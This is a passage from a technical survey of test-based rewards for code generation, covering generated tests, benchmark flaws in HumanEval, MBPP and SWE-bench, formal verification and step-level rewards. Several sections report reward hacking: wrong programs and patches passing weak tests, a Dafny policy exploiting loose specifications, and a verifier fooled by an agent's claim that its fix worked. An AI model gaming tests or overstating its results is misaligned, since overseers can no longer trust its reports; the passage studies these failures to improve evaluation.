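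Models can also misread an ambiguous statement in the same way. One HumanEval problem asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The intended sum has two terms, but the solutions in CodeT's top-ranked group added up the whole list. That group scored 552, with 4 solutions and 138 tests, and the next scored 474, with 3 solutions and 158 tests. Codex wrote both the solutions and the tests, so many of the tests supported the misreading.

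An ambiguous sentence in a synthetic problem may have no intended meaning, so if every solution is based on the same reading of it, the tests at least match a reasonable interpretation. The greater danger is that the models misinterpret a clear sentence, because the tests would then reject correct programs. Chen and colleagues reported that, with a weaker Codex model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct solution outside the top group. They attributed 20% of these failures to ambiguity, missed edge cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

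Missed edge cases cause a different problem. Suppose a program must decide whether a number is the sum of two positive even numbers. Answering "yes" for every even number is right except for 2. If all 16 solutions miss this exception, the vote gives the wrong output for 2. If nine miss it and seven handle it, the 60% rule discards the problem, while both groups qualify under the 40% rule. If 2 is not among the inputs, all 16 solutions agree and the problem passes with tests that cannot catch the mistake.

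So the agreement rule favours weak tests, because each added input can split a group of matching programs but never enlarge it. *CodeScaler* (2026), which used rStar-Coder's tests in reinforcement learning, similarly criticises the rule because challenging test cases often fail the agreement check and are discarded. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) proposes a softer rule, which chooses the program whose outputs match those of the others most often on average. Disagreement on one edge case then no longer splits a group of programs whose outputs otherwise match. This helps in choosing a program, but it doesn't establish which output is correct for the disputed input.

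Large random inputs may also miss the case that exposes a faulty program. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, describe a problem about walking along a row of up to 100,000 squares, where no step may go uphill. One program tries every starting square in turn. With random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly. With steadily falling heights, it needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. rStar-Coder's generator varies the size of the input but does not look for patterns like this. Language models in 2025 were not very good at finding such patterns. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), the best model, Qwen3-32B, exposed 43.8% of faulty programs overall and 21.2% of those that were too slow.

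When a problem has several valid outputs, correct programs can disagree. If a problem asks for tasks in an order that respects their prerequisites, two correct programs may print different orders. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems allow more than one answer. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct but split equally among three valid outputs, 20% each, while 25% share one error. The error then forms the largest group, but it is too small to pass either of rStar-Coder's thresholds. If most correct solutions use the same standard algorithm, the problem passes, but an exact comparison will later reject correct programs that use a different algorithm. The usual remedy is a checker program that tests whether an output meets the conditions in the problem statement. Wang and colleagues had a language model write these checkers, and found that its mistakes led more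 often to rejecting correct answers than to accepting wrong ones.

Dai and colleagues tried to make shared mistakes less likely by changing the problem. If the original problem asks for a program that turns data into text, the model also writes one that recovers the data from the text. A check then tests whether running the first program and then the second returns the original data. The second task needs a different algorithm, so the same misunderstanding is less likely to produce matching errors in both programs. On two sets of contest problems, this raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% over the other methods they tested.

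### Measured error rates of generated tests

The best measurements of generated tests come from older contest problems, where official verdicts show which programs are right. The CodeContests dataset, introduced in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), had tests made largely by altering existing inputs. The paper estimated that these tests and some filtering had cut false positives, meaning programs that pass despite giving wrong outputs, from 62% to 4%. According to He and colleagues, however, 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests are correct in their logic but too slow for the human-written tests.

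The CodeContests tests also reject many correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Wang and colleagues later ran validators on all 1.18 million generated tests and found that only 67.1% had valid inputs. They also ran 1.72 million contest submissions, and on more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Such problems provide almost no signal for reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, but invalid inputs and exact output matching can make tests reject correct programs more often than they accept wrong ones.

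CodeContests+ replaced these tests using a generator, a validator and a checker for each problem, and took the outputs from known solutions. This nearly doubled the number of problems with low rates of both kinds of error. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with each set of tests. The new tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones.

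He and colleagues went further in looking for difficult inputs by having GPT-4o describe flawed programs for each problem and then write generators for inputs that would break them. They ran up to eight human solutions on the inputs and required two of them to agree on more than 90%. The table compares the results on the harder problems with those for CodeContests and for TACO, a 2023 dataset whose inputs came directly from a language model. The first figure in each cell is the share of programs passing the tests that were correct, and the second is the share of correct programs that passed the tests.

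| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18% / 90% | 11% / 100% | 56% / 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34% / 85% | 24% / 99% | 60% / 94% |
| GPT-4o | 63% / 75% | 58% / 92% | 82% / 96% |
| People | 62% / 74% | 57% / 80% | 64% / 89% |

Even with the best tests, 44% of the accepted programs from the smallest model were wrong. The share was lower for GPT-4o, partly because more of its programs were right to begin with. The new tests had a much smaller advantage on programs written by people. He and colleagues attribute this to speed, because 30.0% of the models' wrong programs were too slow, compared with 14.9% of people's, and the larger tests are especially good at catching slow programs.

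All of these tests relied on human solutions. He and colleagues also ran a small experiment without them, which is closer to rStar-Coder's situation. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a slow program that tries every possibility, reasoning that such a program is easier to get right than a fast one. They used its outputs on ten small edge cases as the tests, and added one input of maximum size, on which a program being tested only had to finish in time.

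On 165 problems with 50 solutions each, the slow-program tests had a false-positive rate of 17.7% and a false-negative rate of 2.2%. AceCoder, in which a model writes inputs and outputs directly and another model's solution is used to filter them, had rates of 32.5% and 2.6%. If 20% of attempts were right, 58% of the programs accepted by the slow-program tests would be right, compared with 43% for AceCoder. rStar-Coder has no equivalent figures, because it checked whether the test outputs were correct but didn't measure how many wrong programs passed the tests.

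Stricter tests can raise the false-negative rate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the mean false-positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, more of the supposedly correct solutions failed. Some of these failures came from invalid tests and others from real bugs that the old tests had missed. *CodeHacker* (2026) treats a large drop in the pass rate of such solutions as a sign that the new tests have exposed wrong programs. Without an official verdict, the drop alone cannot show whether the test or the program is wrong.

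## HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench: programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Suppose a function is meant to return the median of a list of numbers. It sorts the list and returns the middle element, or the later of the two middle elements if the length is even. For [3, 1, 2] it correctly returns 2. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, but the median is 2.5, the average of the two middle elements. If every test uses a list of odd length, the function passes all of them, however many there are.

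With random inputs, the chance of missing a fault depends on how many inputs trigger it. If a share *f* of the inputs trigger the fault, one test misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When a fault affects a fraction *f* = 1% of inputs, 50 tests miss it 61% of the time and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing a fault to 5% takes about 3/*f* tests, or about 3,000 for a fault that affects one input in a thousand.

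The share *f* depends on how the inputs are generated. For the median function, it is close to 50% if a generator picks list lengths at random, and zero if the generator makes only lists of odd length. More tests help in the first case but not in the second. The formula also describes only one program, but a policy in training writes many. Of 1,000 programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about 49 would pass all 300 random tests.

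HumanEval has far fewer tests than that, about ten per problem. MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, has about three. Researchers later extended both sets to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The table gives the chance of missing a fault with each number of tests.

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | MBPP (3 tests) | HumanEval (10 tests) | MBPP+ (105 tests) | HumanEval+ (764 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
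| 10% | 73% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 35% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

These figures assume random inputs. People often choose tests to cover special cases, so a small hand-written set can do better than the table suggests.

### EvalPlus: 80 times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built HumanEval+ to find out how many accepted programs were wrong. Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT read the reference solution to each problem and write about 30 inputs likely to expose errors. It then made about 1,000 more by altering these, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. For each input, it compared the tested program's output with the reference solution's. For 83 of the 164 problems, the team also wrote conditions that inputs must meet, so that programs would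 not fail on inputs the problem did not allow.

The team tested 26 models of the time. GPT-4's programs passed the original tests on 145 problems and the extended tests on 125, so about one in seven of the programs accepted by the original tests was wrong. Across the models, the success rate for a single sampled program fell by up to 19.3%. The share of problems with at least one passing program among 100 attempts fell by up to 28.9%.

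One of ChatGPT's programs was supposed to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not keep its elements in order. The order happened to come out right for the numbers in the original tests, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. One checks whether a date is valid, but because of missing brackets it rejects the 31st of every month. None of the original tests exposed this. If the team had used that solution to compute the expected outputs for new tests, those tests would have rejected correct programs, so the team rewrote the reference solutions first.

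### What leaky tests did to training

The models in that study are out of date, but researchers still use MBPP's original tests as a reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects a policy. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the tests added in MBPP+.

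Zhang then trained two versions of the model on the same 250 problems, with five runs of each. The versions differed only in whether their reward came from the original tests or the added ones. After 400 training steps, Zhang scored both with the stricter tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on the new problems.

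So the wrong programs inflated the reward without doing measurable harm. This is limited evidence that they are harmless, though, because both versions improved by only about two points on the new problems. The data are also compatible with a loss of up to 0.75 points from the wrong programs, over a third of that gain.

Zhang argues that training rewarded mistakes the model already made instead of teaching it new ones. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow during training. When a right and a wrong program for the same problem both pass the original tests, they get the same advantage, so training does not favor the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones, so wrong programs received all of the positive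 advantage. Results were similar for two other small models but might differ for larger models or longer training. A policy that can tamper with its tests poses a different problem.

The stricter tests also had errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that only 47.6% were actually wrong. In the other cases, the added tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required a particular convention or timed out. For the two other models, the shares of programs that were actually wrong were 45.4% and 62.8%. Counting every program that fails a bigger test suite as a false positive can therefore overstate the problem by about a factor of two.

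The false positives were also concentrated in a few problems. On the 77 training problems that the initial sample had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of these false positives. A developer can find such problems before training by drawing 16 samples for each problem, if a stricter set of tests exists to compare with.

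### How repository tests work

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a resolved issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and it writes a patch (a set of changes to the code).

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that a model's patch must pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place, so they check that the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch breaks nothing else. The model doesn't see either set.

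The developers wrote the first set of tests to check one particular fix, which they could also read, and not to separate every right patch from every wrong one. The tests can therefore reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, but both kinds of error remained.

### Wrong patches that pass

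Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models look for patches that pass a task's tests without resolving the issue. The first version, in June 2026, reported such patches for 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.6%; Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%). In November, Rajan lowered the figure to 11 tasks (22.4%) because the only passing patches for the other three were the developers' own fix.

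The corrected audit counts a task only if a passing patch and the developers' fix give different results when run on the same inputs. A different result doesn't always make the patch wrong, because the issue may not specify what should happen in that case. The last column of the table counts only differences on cases that the issue describes.

| Model searching for patches | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on a case in the issue |
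|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without access to the developers' fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The estimates are rough because they come from only 49 tasks in two projects. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.4% figure runs from about 13% to 36%. The comparison between models is more informative, because the rate more than doubled while the tests stayed the same. The false-positive rate of tests, like that of judging models, therefore depends on which model writes the solutions. The last row is the closest to training, where the policy doesn't see the developers' fix.

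These rates come from a deliberate search for wrong patches. To see how often such patches appear in ordinary training data, Rajan examined a public collection of 5,016 trajectories used to fine-tune a coding model. Each trajectory was included because its patch had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose text differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different result from the reference fix on a case the issue describes.

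A language model then reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output. When a second model's review is included, the figure is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. The rates in two other public training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%, and no person checked the models' judgements in any of the three sets.

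An audit's rule for calling a difference a mistake can affect its results more than its tests do. On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%. *TestJack*, another 2026 audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but the gap probably comes mainly from their rules. *TestJack* writes new tests and keeps those that the reference fix passes, while Rajan also required three model verdicts against each patch. Before any model review, 542 of Rajan's patches, or 40%, had differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Rajan's 0.9% is a lower bound, and some of the patches that *TestJack* rejected may be valid alternatives to the reference.

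### Right patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

On 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so any patch that uses another name fails before any results are compared. On another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, the original fix for one task resolved three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests check all three,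 but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed. Flawed tests are naturally more common among such tasks, much as wrong reference answers were more common among the unsolved problems in rStar-Math. If every task outside the audit were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

A task is often useless for training if its tests require a name that the task description doesn't mention, because every attempt fails unless the model already knows the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were judged almost impossible in the audit. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. On tasks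 like these, the tests may reward memory more than programming skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Engineers marked 34.1% of tasks as broken, and a review led by AI agents marked 27.4%. The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which were the most common complaint on 9.4% of tasks in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agents' review.

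SWE-bench Pro then repaired or removed 480 of the tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan checked 100 tasks from the repaired version and, for 23 of them, still found a wrong patch that passes the tests.

### Tests written as repairs

Expert repairs are slow, so developers would like a language model to write the missing tests. Rajan tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 tasks, asking for tests that would reject the wrong patches found earlier. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) were defective because they failed on the developers' own fix. The six that Rajan examined closely had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding these tests to a reward would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

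Another model could not reliably judge whether the new tests worked. Rajan was able to check 61 rulings that a test would stop a wrong patch by running the test, and 30 of them were wrong. In one run, the judging model reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. The first version of the audit had relied on such rulings when it reported nine successful repairs out of 11.

A better method is to run each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and keep the test only if the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule and newer models, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data described above. But the rule doesn't stop tests from being too narrow. The pylint test would satisfy the rule, because the reference fix contains `get_annotation` and a wrong patch probably doesn't. To catch that fault, the test must also be run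 on at least one correct patch written differently. *SWEPatchTest*, a 2026 benchmark that Rajan cites, checks whether model-written tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Only 9.21% of the tests did both.

### Proof instead of tests

Even good tests cover only a sample of inputs. If a fault appears for just one value of a 32-bit number, a random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of finding it, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about 13 billion tests. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that a program behaves correctly on every allowed input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step.

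Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits language models well. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. A checker therefore almost never accepts a program that breaks its specification, though it can reject a correct program if the model fails to find a proof.

The obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it takes. Published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code, and large ones can take experts years, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Language models are now reducing this labour. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries,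 in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs are about the compiled code, which is what the computer runs.

The specifications came from the libraries' existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about all inputs and proved them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work found hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed.

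The guarantee covers only 239 entry points to the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, and assumes a simplified model of the processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the program will not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks, but it may still return the wrong answer. The faulty median function never crashes on a non-empty list of numbers, so a proof of this kind would not reveal its error.

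### The gap between the statement and what was wanted

A specification can also describe the right answer, but someone has to write it correctly. One natural specification for the median requires at least half of the list to be less than or equal to the result, and at least half to be greater than or equal to it. The faulty function meets this for every non-empty list. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, and three of the four elements are at most 3 while two are at least 3. A proof checker would rightly accept a proof that the function meets the specification, although the function gives the wrong median for most lists of even length. The specification needs another clause for averaging the two middle elements, which a person who forgot to test even lengths could easily forget too.

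Tan used reinforcement learning to train a policy on specifications with such gaps. The policy wrote programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for problems adapted from an older set of programming exercises. During training, the share of programs that passed the verifier rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the improvement came from programs that the verifier correctly accepted because they met a weak specification, even though they didn't solve the problem it was meant to describe.

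Tan then removed the tasks with weak or incomplete specifications and let the policy see the verifier's error messages and try again. The pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results are not directly comparable, because both the tasks and the training method changed. But the second is better evidence of programming ability, because the policy had fewer loopholes to use.

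Writing good specifications is hard even for experts. Tan mentions a project to check a modern theorem in Lean, a language for formal proofs, in which a team of mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem. Published statements contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal mathematics that reported 4,833 issues. Some statements were trivially true, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove. Faulty tests can likewise accept wrong programs or reject correct ones.

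If a language model also writes the specification, it may misread the task, and the proof will then show only that the program matches the misreading. Gupta and Joshi describe a system for mathematics in which a model translated each proposed answer into a formal statement before trying to prove it. The precision was 84.5%, so about one accepted answer in six was wrong. Checking a translation requires a source outside the model. For some software, that source can be a published standard. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib compression follows its public standard. Most programming tasks come with only a few sentences of ordinary language, so a person still has to decide whether the formal version means the same thing.

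## Labelling parts of a program and steps of a coding agent

Tests run on a finished program, so their results are outcome labels. A failed test doesn't show which line caused the failure or whether an early plan or edit was sound. This matters more as attempts get longer. A coding agent, a language model that searches files, edits them and runs commands, may take a hundred actions trying to fix one bug. Training on the outcome makes all hundred actions less likely if the patch fails, including the search that found the faulty file, and more likely if it passes, including the actions that didn't help.

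As in mathematics, developers can turn outcome labels into step labels by continuing from a step many times and checking the results.

### Completing a partial program

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, treated each line of a program as a step. They cut the program off after a line, had the policy complete it up to 20 times, and ran the completed programs on the problem's tests. They labelled the partial program +1 if any completion passed every test and −1 if all 20 failed.

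Binary search avoids checking every line. It starts in the middle, moves to later lines if at least one completion passes, and moves to earlier lines if none does. It stops at the first line after which no completion passes, and that line and all later ones get the label −1.

Suppose the policy writes this function for the median, and the tests include lists with repeated numbers.

| Line | Code | Completions from this point | Label |
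|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def median(values):` | not tried | +1 |
| 2 | `n = len(values)` | not tried | +1 |
| 3 | `middle = n // 2` | one passes | +1 |
| 4 | `values = sorted(set(values))` | all 20 fail | −1 |
| 5 | `return values[middle]` | not tried | −1 |

One completion from line 3 sorts the list, averages the two middle elements if *n* is even, and passes. The search then tries line 4, which removes repeated numbers. This turns [1, 1, 4] into [1, 4], and every completion fails because the original list is lost. The search needs at most 40 completions here. For a 50-line program it needs at most 120, while checking every line needs up to 1,000.

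### When the completions mislead

As in mathematics, these labels depend on the policy's skill as well as on the step. Suppose line 3 were `middle = n // 2 + 1`, which is the wrong position. A completion can ignore that value and calculate the position again. If the policy does this in one attempt out of ten, at least one of 20 completions passes with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the wrong line gets +1. Programs are easy to repair because later lines can overwrite earlier values. A strong policy could even recover from line 4 by writing a second function called `median`, since Python uses the latest definition.

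A weak policy causes the opposite error. If it completes a sound beginning correctly only 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all of 20 completions will fail. Binary search can then spread this error to other lines. If the only bug is on line 5 but every completion from line 3 happens to fail, the search moves to earlier lines, and lines 3 and 4 get −1 even though both are correct.

The soft label in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) is the share of completions that succeed. It distinguishes one success from twenty, but it still depends on the skill of the model writing the completions. In the examples above, the repairable mistake would score about 0.10 and the sound beginning about 0.05.

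*FunPRM* (2026) treats each function as a step and uses test results from finished programs to correct the noisier scores of partial ones. For all five models tested, its scorer was better than the comparison methods at choosing among sampled programs on two sets of programming problems. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) instead changes or rewrites individual lines and reruns the program.

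### What line scores added to training

Dai and colleagues trained a process reward model on their labels. They used it to reward the policy at the end of each line and to initialize the value model, the part of the training algorithm that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response.

The policy could collect more line rewards by writing more lines, so the team divided each reward by the number of lines. It could also add comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so the team gave comments a label of 0. They also multiplied the line rewards by 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and by 0.025 for programs that passed. With scores between −1 and 1, a failing program could get at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so good line scores could never make up for a failed test.

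The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that each policy solved in a single attempt.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-7B, tests only | Qwen2.5-7B, with line scores | Doubao-Lite, tests only | Doubao-Lite, with line scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.9 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| Medium | 13.7 | 15.3 | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Hard | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| All | 27.5 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 29.8 |

The main argument for line scores is that a policy learns nothing from the tests when every attempt fails. Yet results barely improved on hard problems, where this happens most, probably because completions usually fail on these problems too. Every line then gets −1, so the labels don't distinguish between lines.

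When the team trained the scorer on all the labelled programs, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9%, worse than with tests alone. It reached 29.8% only when they trained the scorer on just the failed programs whose beginnings could be completed. They compared these options on LiveCodeBench itself, so the final figure is probably slightly too high.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to produce the labels. The team took programs from four stages of an earlier tests-only training run, then generated up to 20 completions at every check. They didn't test whether using the same computation for more tests-only training would have worked as well. They also thought wrong code was unlikely to pass all the tests, although EvalPlus had already found many programs that did. A completion that passes weak tests by luck gives every line before it a +1 label.

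### Training a model to predict test results

Researchers can also use test results to train a model to judge whole programs, which is useful for new problems that have no tests. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, did this with Llama 2 and CodeLlama models. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 programs per MBPP problem and ran the tests. They trained the model that writes programs on the ones that passed, and trained a verifier on pairs of passing and failing programs.

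For this they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They then scored each new program by the probability the verifier assigned to it. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 programs raised accuracy by 4 to 12 percentage points over earlier methods. They also tried using the verifier to select training programs for the next round, keeping the eight best of those that passed the tests, but found no substantial gain.

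Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Reasoning Through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*, trained a similar verifier on about 277,000 programs from several models. They rejected step labels as too expensive. Training on code alone gave worse results, so they had the model that wrote each program explain why it was correct, and gave the verifier both the program and the explanation. This helped, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong program could mislead the verifier.

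### R2E-Gym: tests, a trajectory model, or both

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with a learned verifier on the same patches. The coding agent, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Each method then chose one patch per issue, which counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Another trained agent explored the repository and wrote tests meant to reproduce the bug. The verifier first kept the patches that passed the most existing project tests, then ranked them by how many of the new tests they passed.

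**Trajectory model.** A 14-billion-parameter model read the issue, the patch, and the agent's thoughts, actions and command outputs. The team had trained it on right and wrong trajectories to answer YES or NO, and its score was

*s* = P(YES) / [P(YES) + P(NO)].

The combined verifier kept only the patches that the trajectory model scored highest and ranked them by the number of tests passed. It also added the model's score *s* to that number, which only broke ties because *s* lies between 0 and 1.

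| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Trajectory model | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

The gain from combining the two verifiers suggests that they often fail on different patches. Tests can't distinguish between two patches that behave the same on every tested input. On most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and wrong patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct fix. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

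The trajectory model can separate patches that tie on the tests, but it can be misled by what the agent writes. In one example, it accepted a wrong patch to SymPy after the agent said that the fix worked. The two passages with the highest average attention scores, which measure how heavily the model weights each part of its input, were both statements of this kind. Such scores are only weak evidence of what caused a decision, however. Without the trajectory, accuracy in choosing patches fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model relies on the agent's thoughts, but the trajectory also contains real evidence, such as error messages and test output.

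A confident summary therefore can't help a patch that fails a good test, and the trajectory model can detect careless work that the tests miss. More than half of the improvement over the trajectory model alone came from the project's existing tests, which raised the score to 47.4%. The generated tests added the other 3.6 points. Once there were many patches, adding tests helped more than adding patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%.

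Both verifiers scored finished patches, so this experiment doesn't show whether step labels are useful. The trajectory model also depends on the tests used to label its training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan's audit, before it was corrected in November, found wrong patches that passed the tests on at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks. *SWE-RM* (2025) used a newer model but still gave each complete trajectory a single score.

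### Step rewards for coding agents

Simple rules are the easiest way to produce step rewards. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) scored actions on criteria such as opening a relevant file, running without errors and avoiding repetition, then trained a model to predict the scores. At each step, the agent took the candidate action with the highest predicted score. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the number resolved fell from 57 to 51, while the average cost rose from $0.029 to $0.053. The drop of six tasks could be chance, but the scores also barely differed between resolved and unresolved tasks, averaging 0.489 and 0.482 respectively.

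Replaying an agent from intermediate points would be closer to the method for programs, but it needs many runs. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents looking for the files that an issue affects. The researchers ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 trajectories, but the effects of single steps were still too weak to locate.

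If the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between the success rates from two starting points, each estimated from eight runs, has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 percentage points, enough to detect a five-point effect, would take 800 runs from each starting point. Asking a language model to find the decisive step takes less computation, but the judges in this study changed which step they picked when they could also see later steps. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a judge with repeated runs. The judge picks one segment that may have been decisive, and the system runs continuations only from the start and end of that segment.

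Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, avoided continuations by running the task's hidden tests after every edit. They scored the state of the repository as

(share of target tests fixed) − 0.1 if any working test broke − 0.5 × (share of working tests broken),

and rewarded each edit in proportion to the change in this score. Suppose there are four tests to fix and 100 that already pass. An edit that fixes two raises the score from 0 to 0.5. If the next edit fixes the other two but breaks four working tests, the score becomes 1 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.88, a rise of 0.38. Repairing the damage adds 0.12. An agent can't profit by breaking code and repairing it, because the loss comes first.

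The agent also got a smaller reward for finding and opening the files that the reference fix changed. Part of each reward went to earlier actions, so a search that led to a good edit also got credit. All these rewards were added to the usual outcome advantage.

Cui and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with several methods, using the same tasks and the same number of attempts.

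| Training method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Final outcome only | 58.2% | 33.9% |
| Model judge with a written list of criteria | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| Comparing actions taken from similar states (GraphGPO) | 59.9% | 35.1% |
| Tests after every edit (SWE-MILE) | 63.8% | 39.3% |

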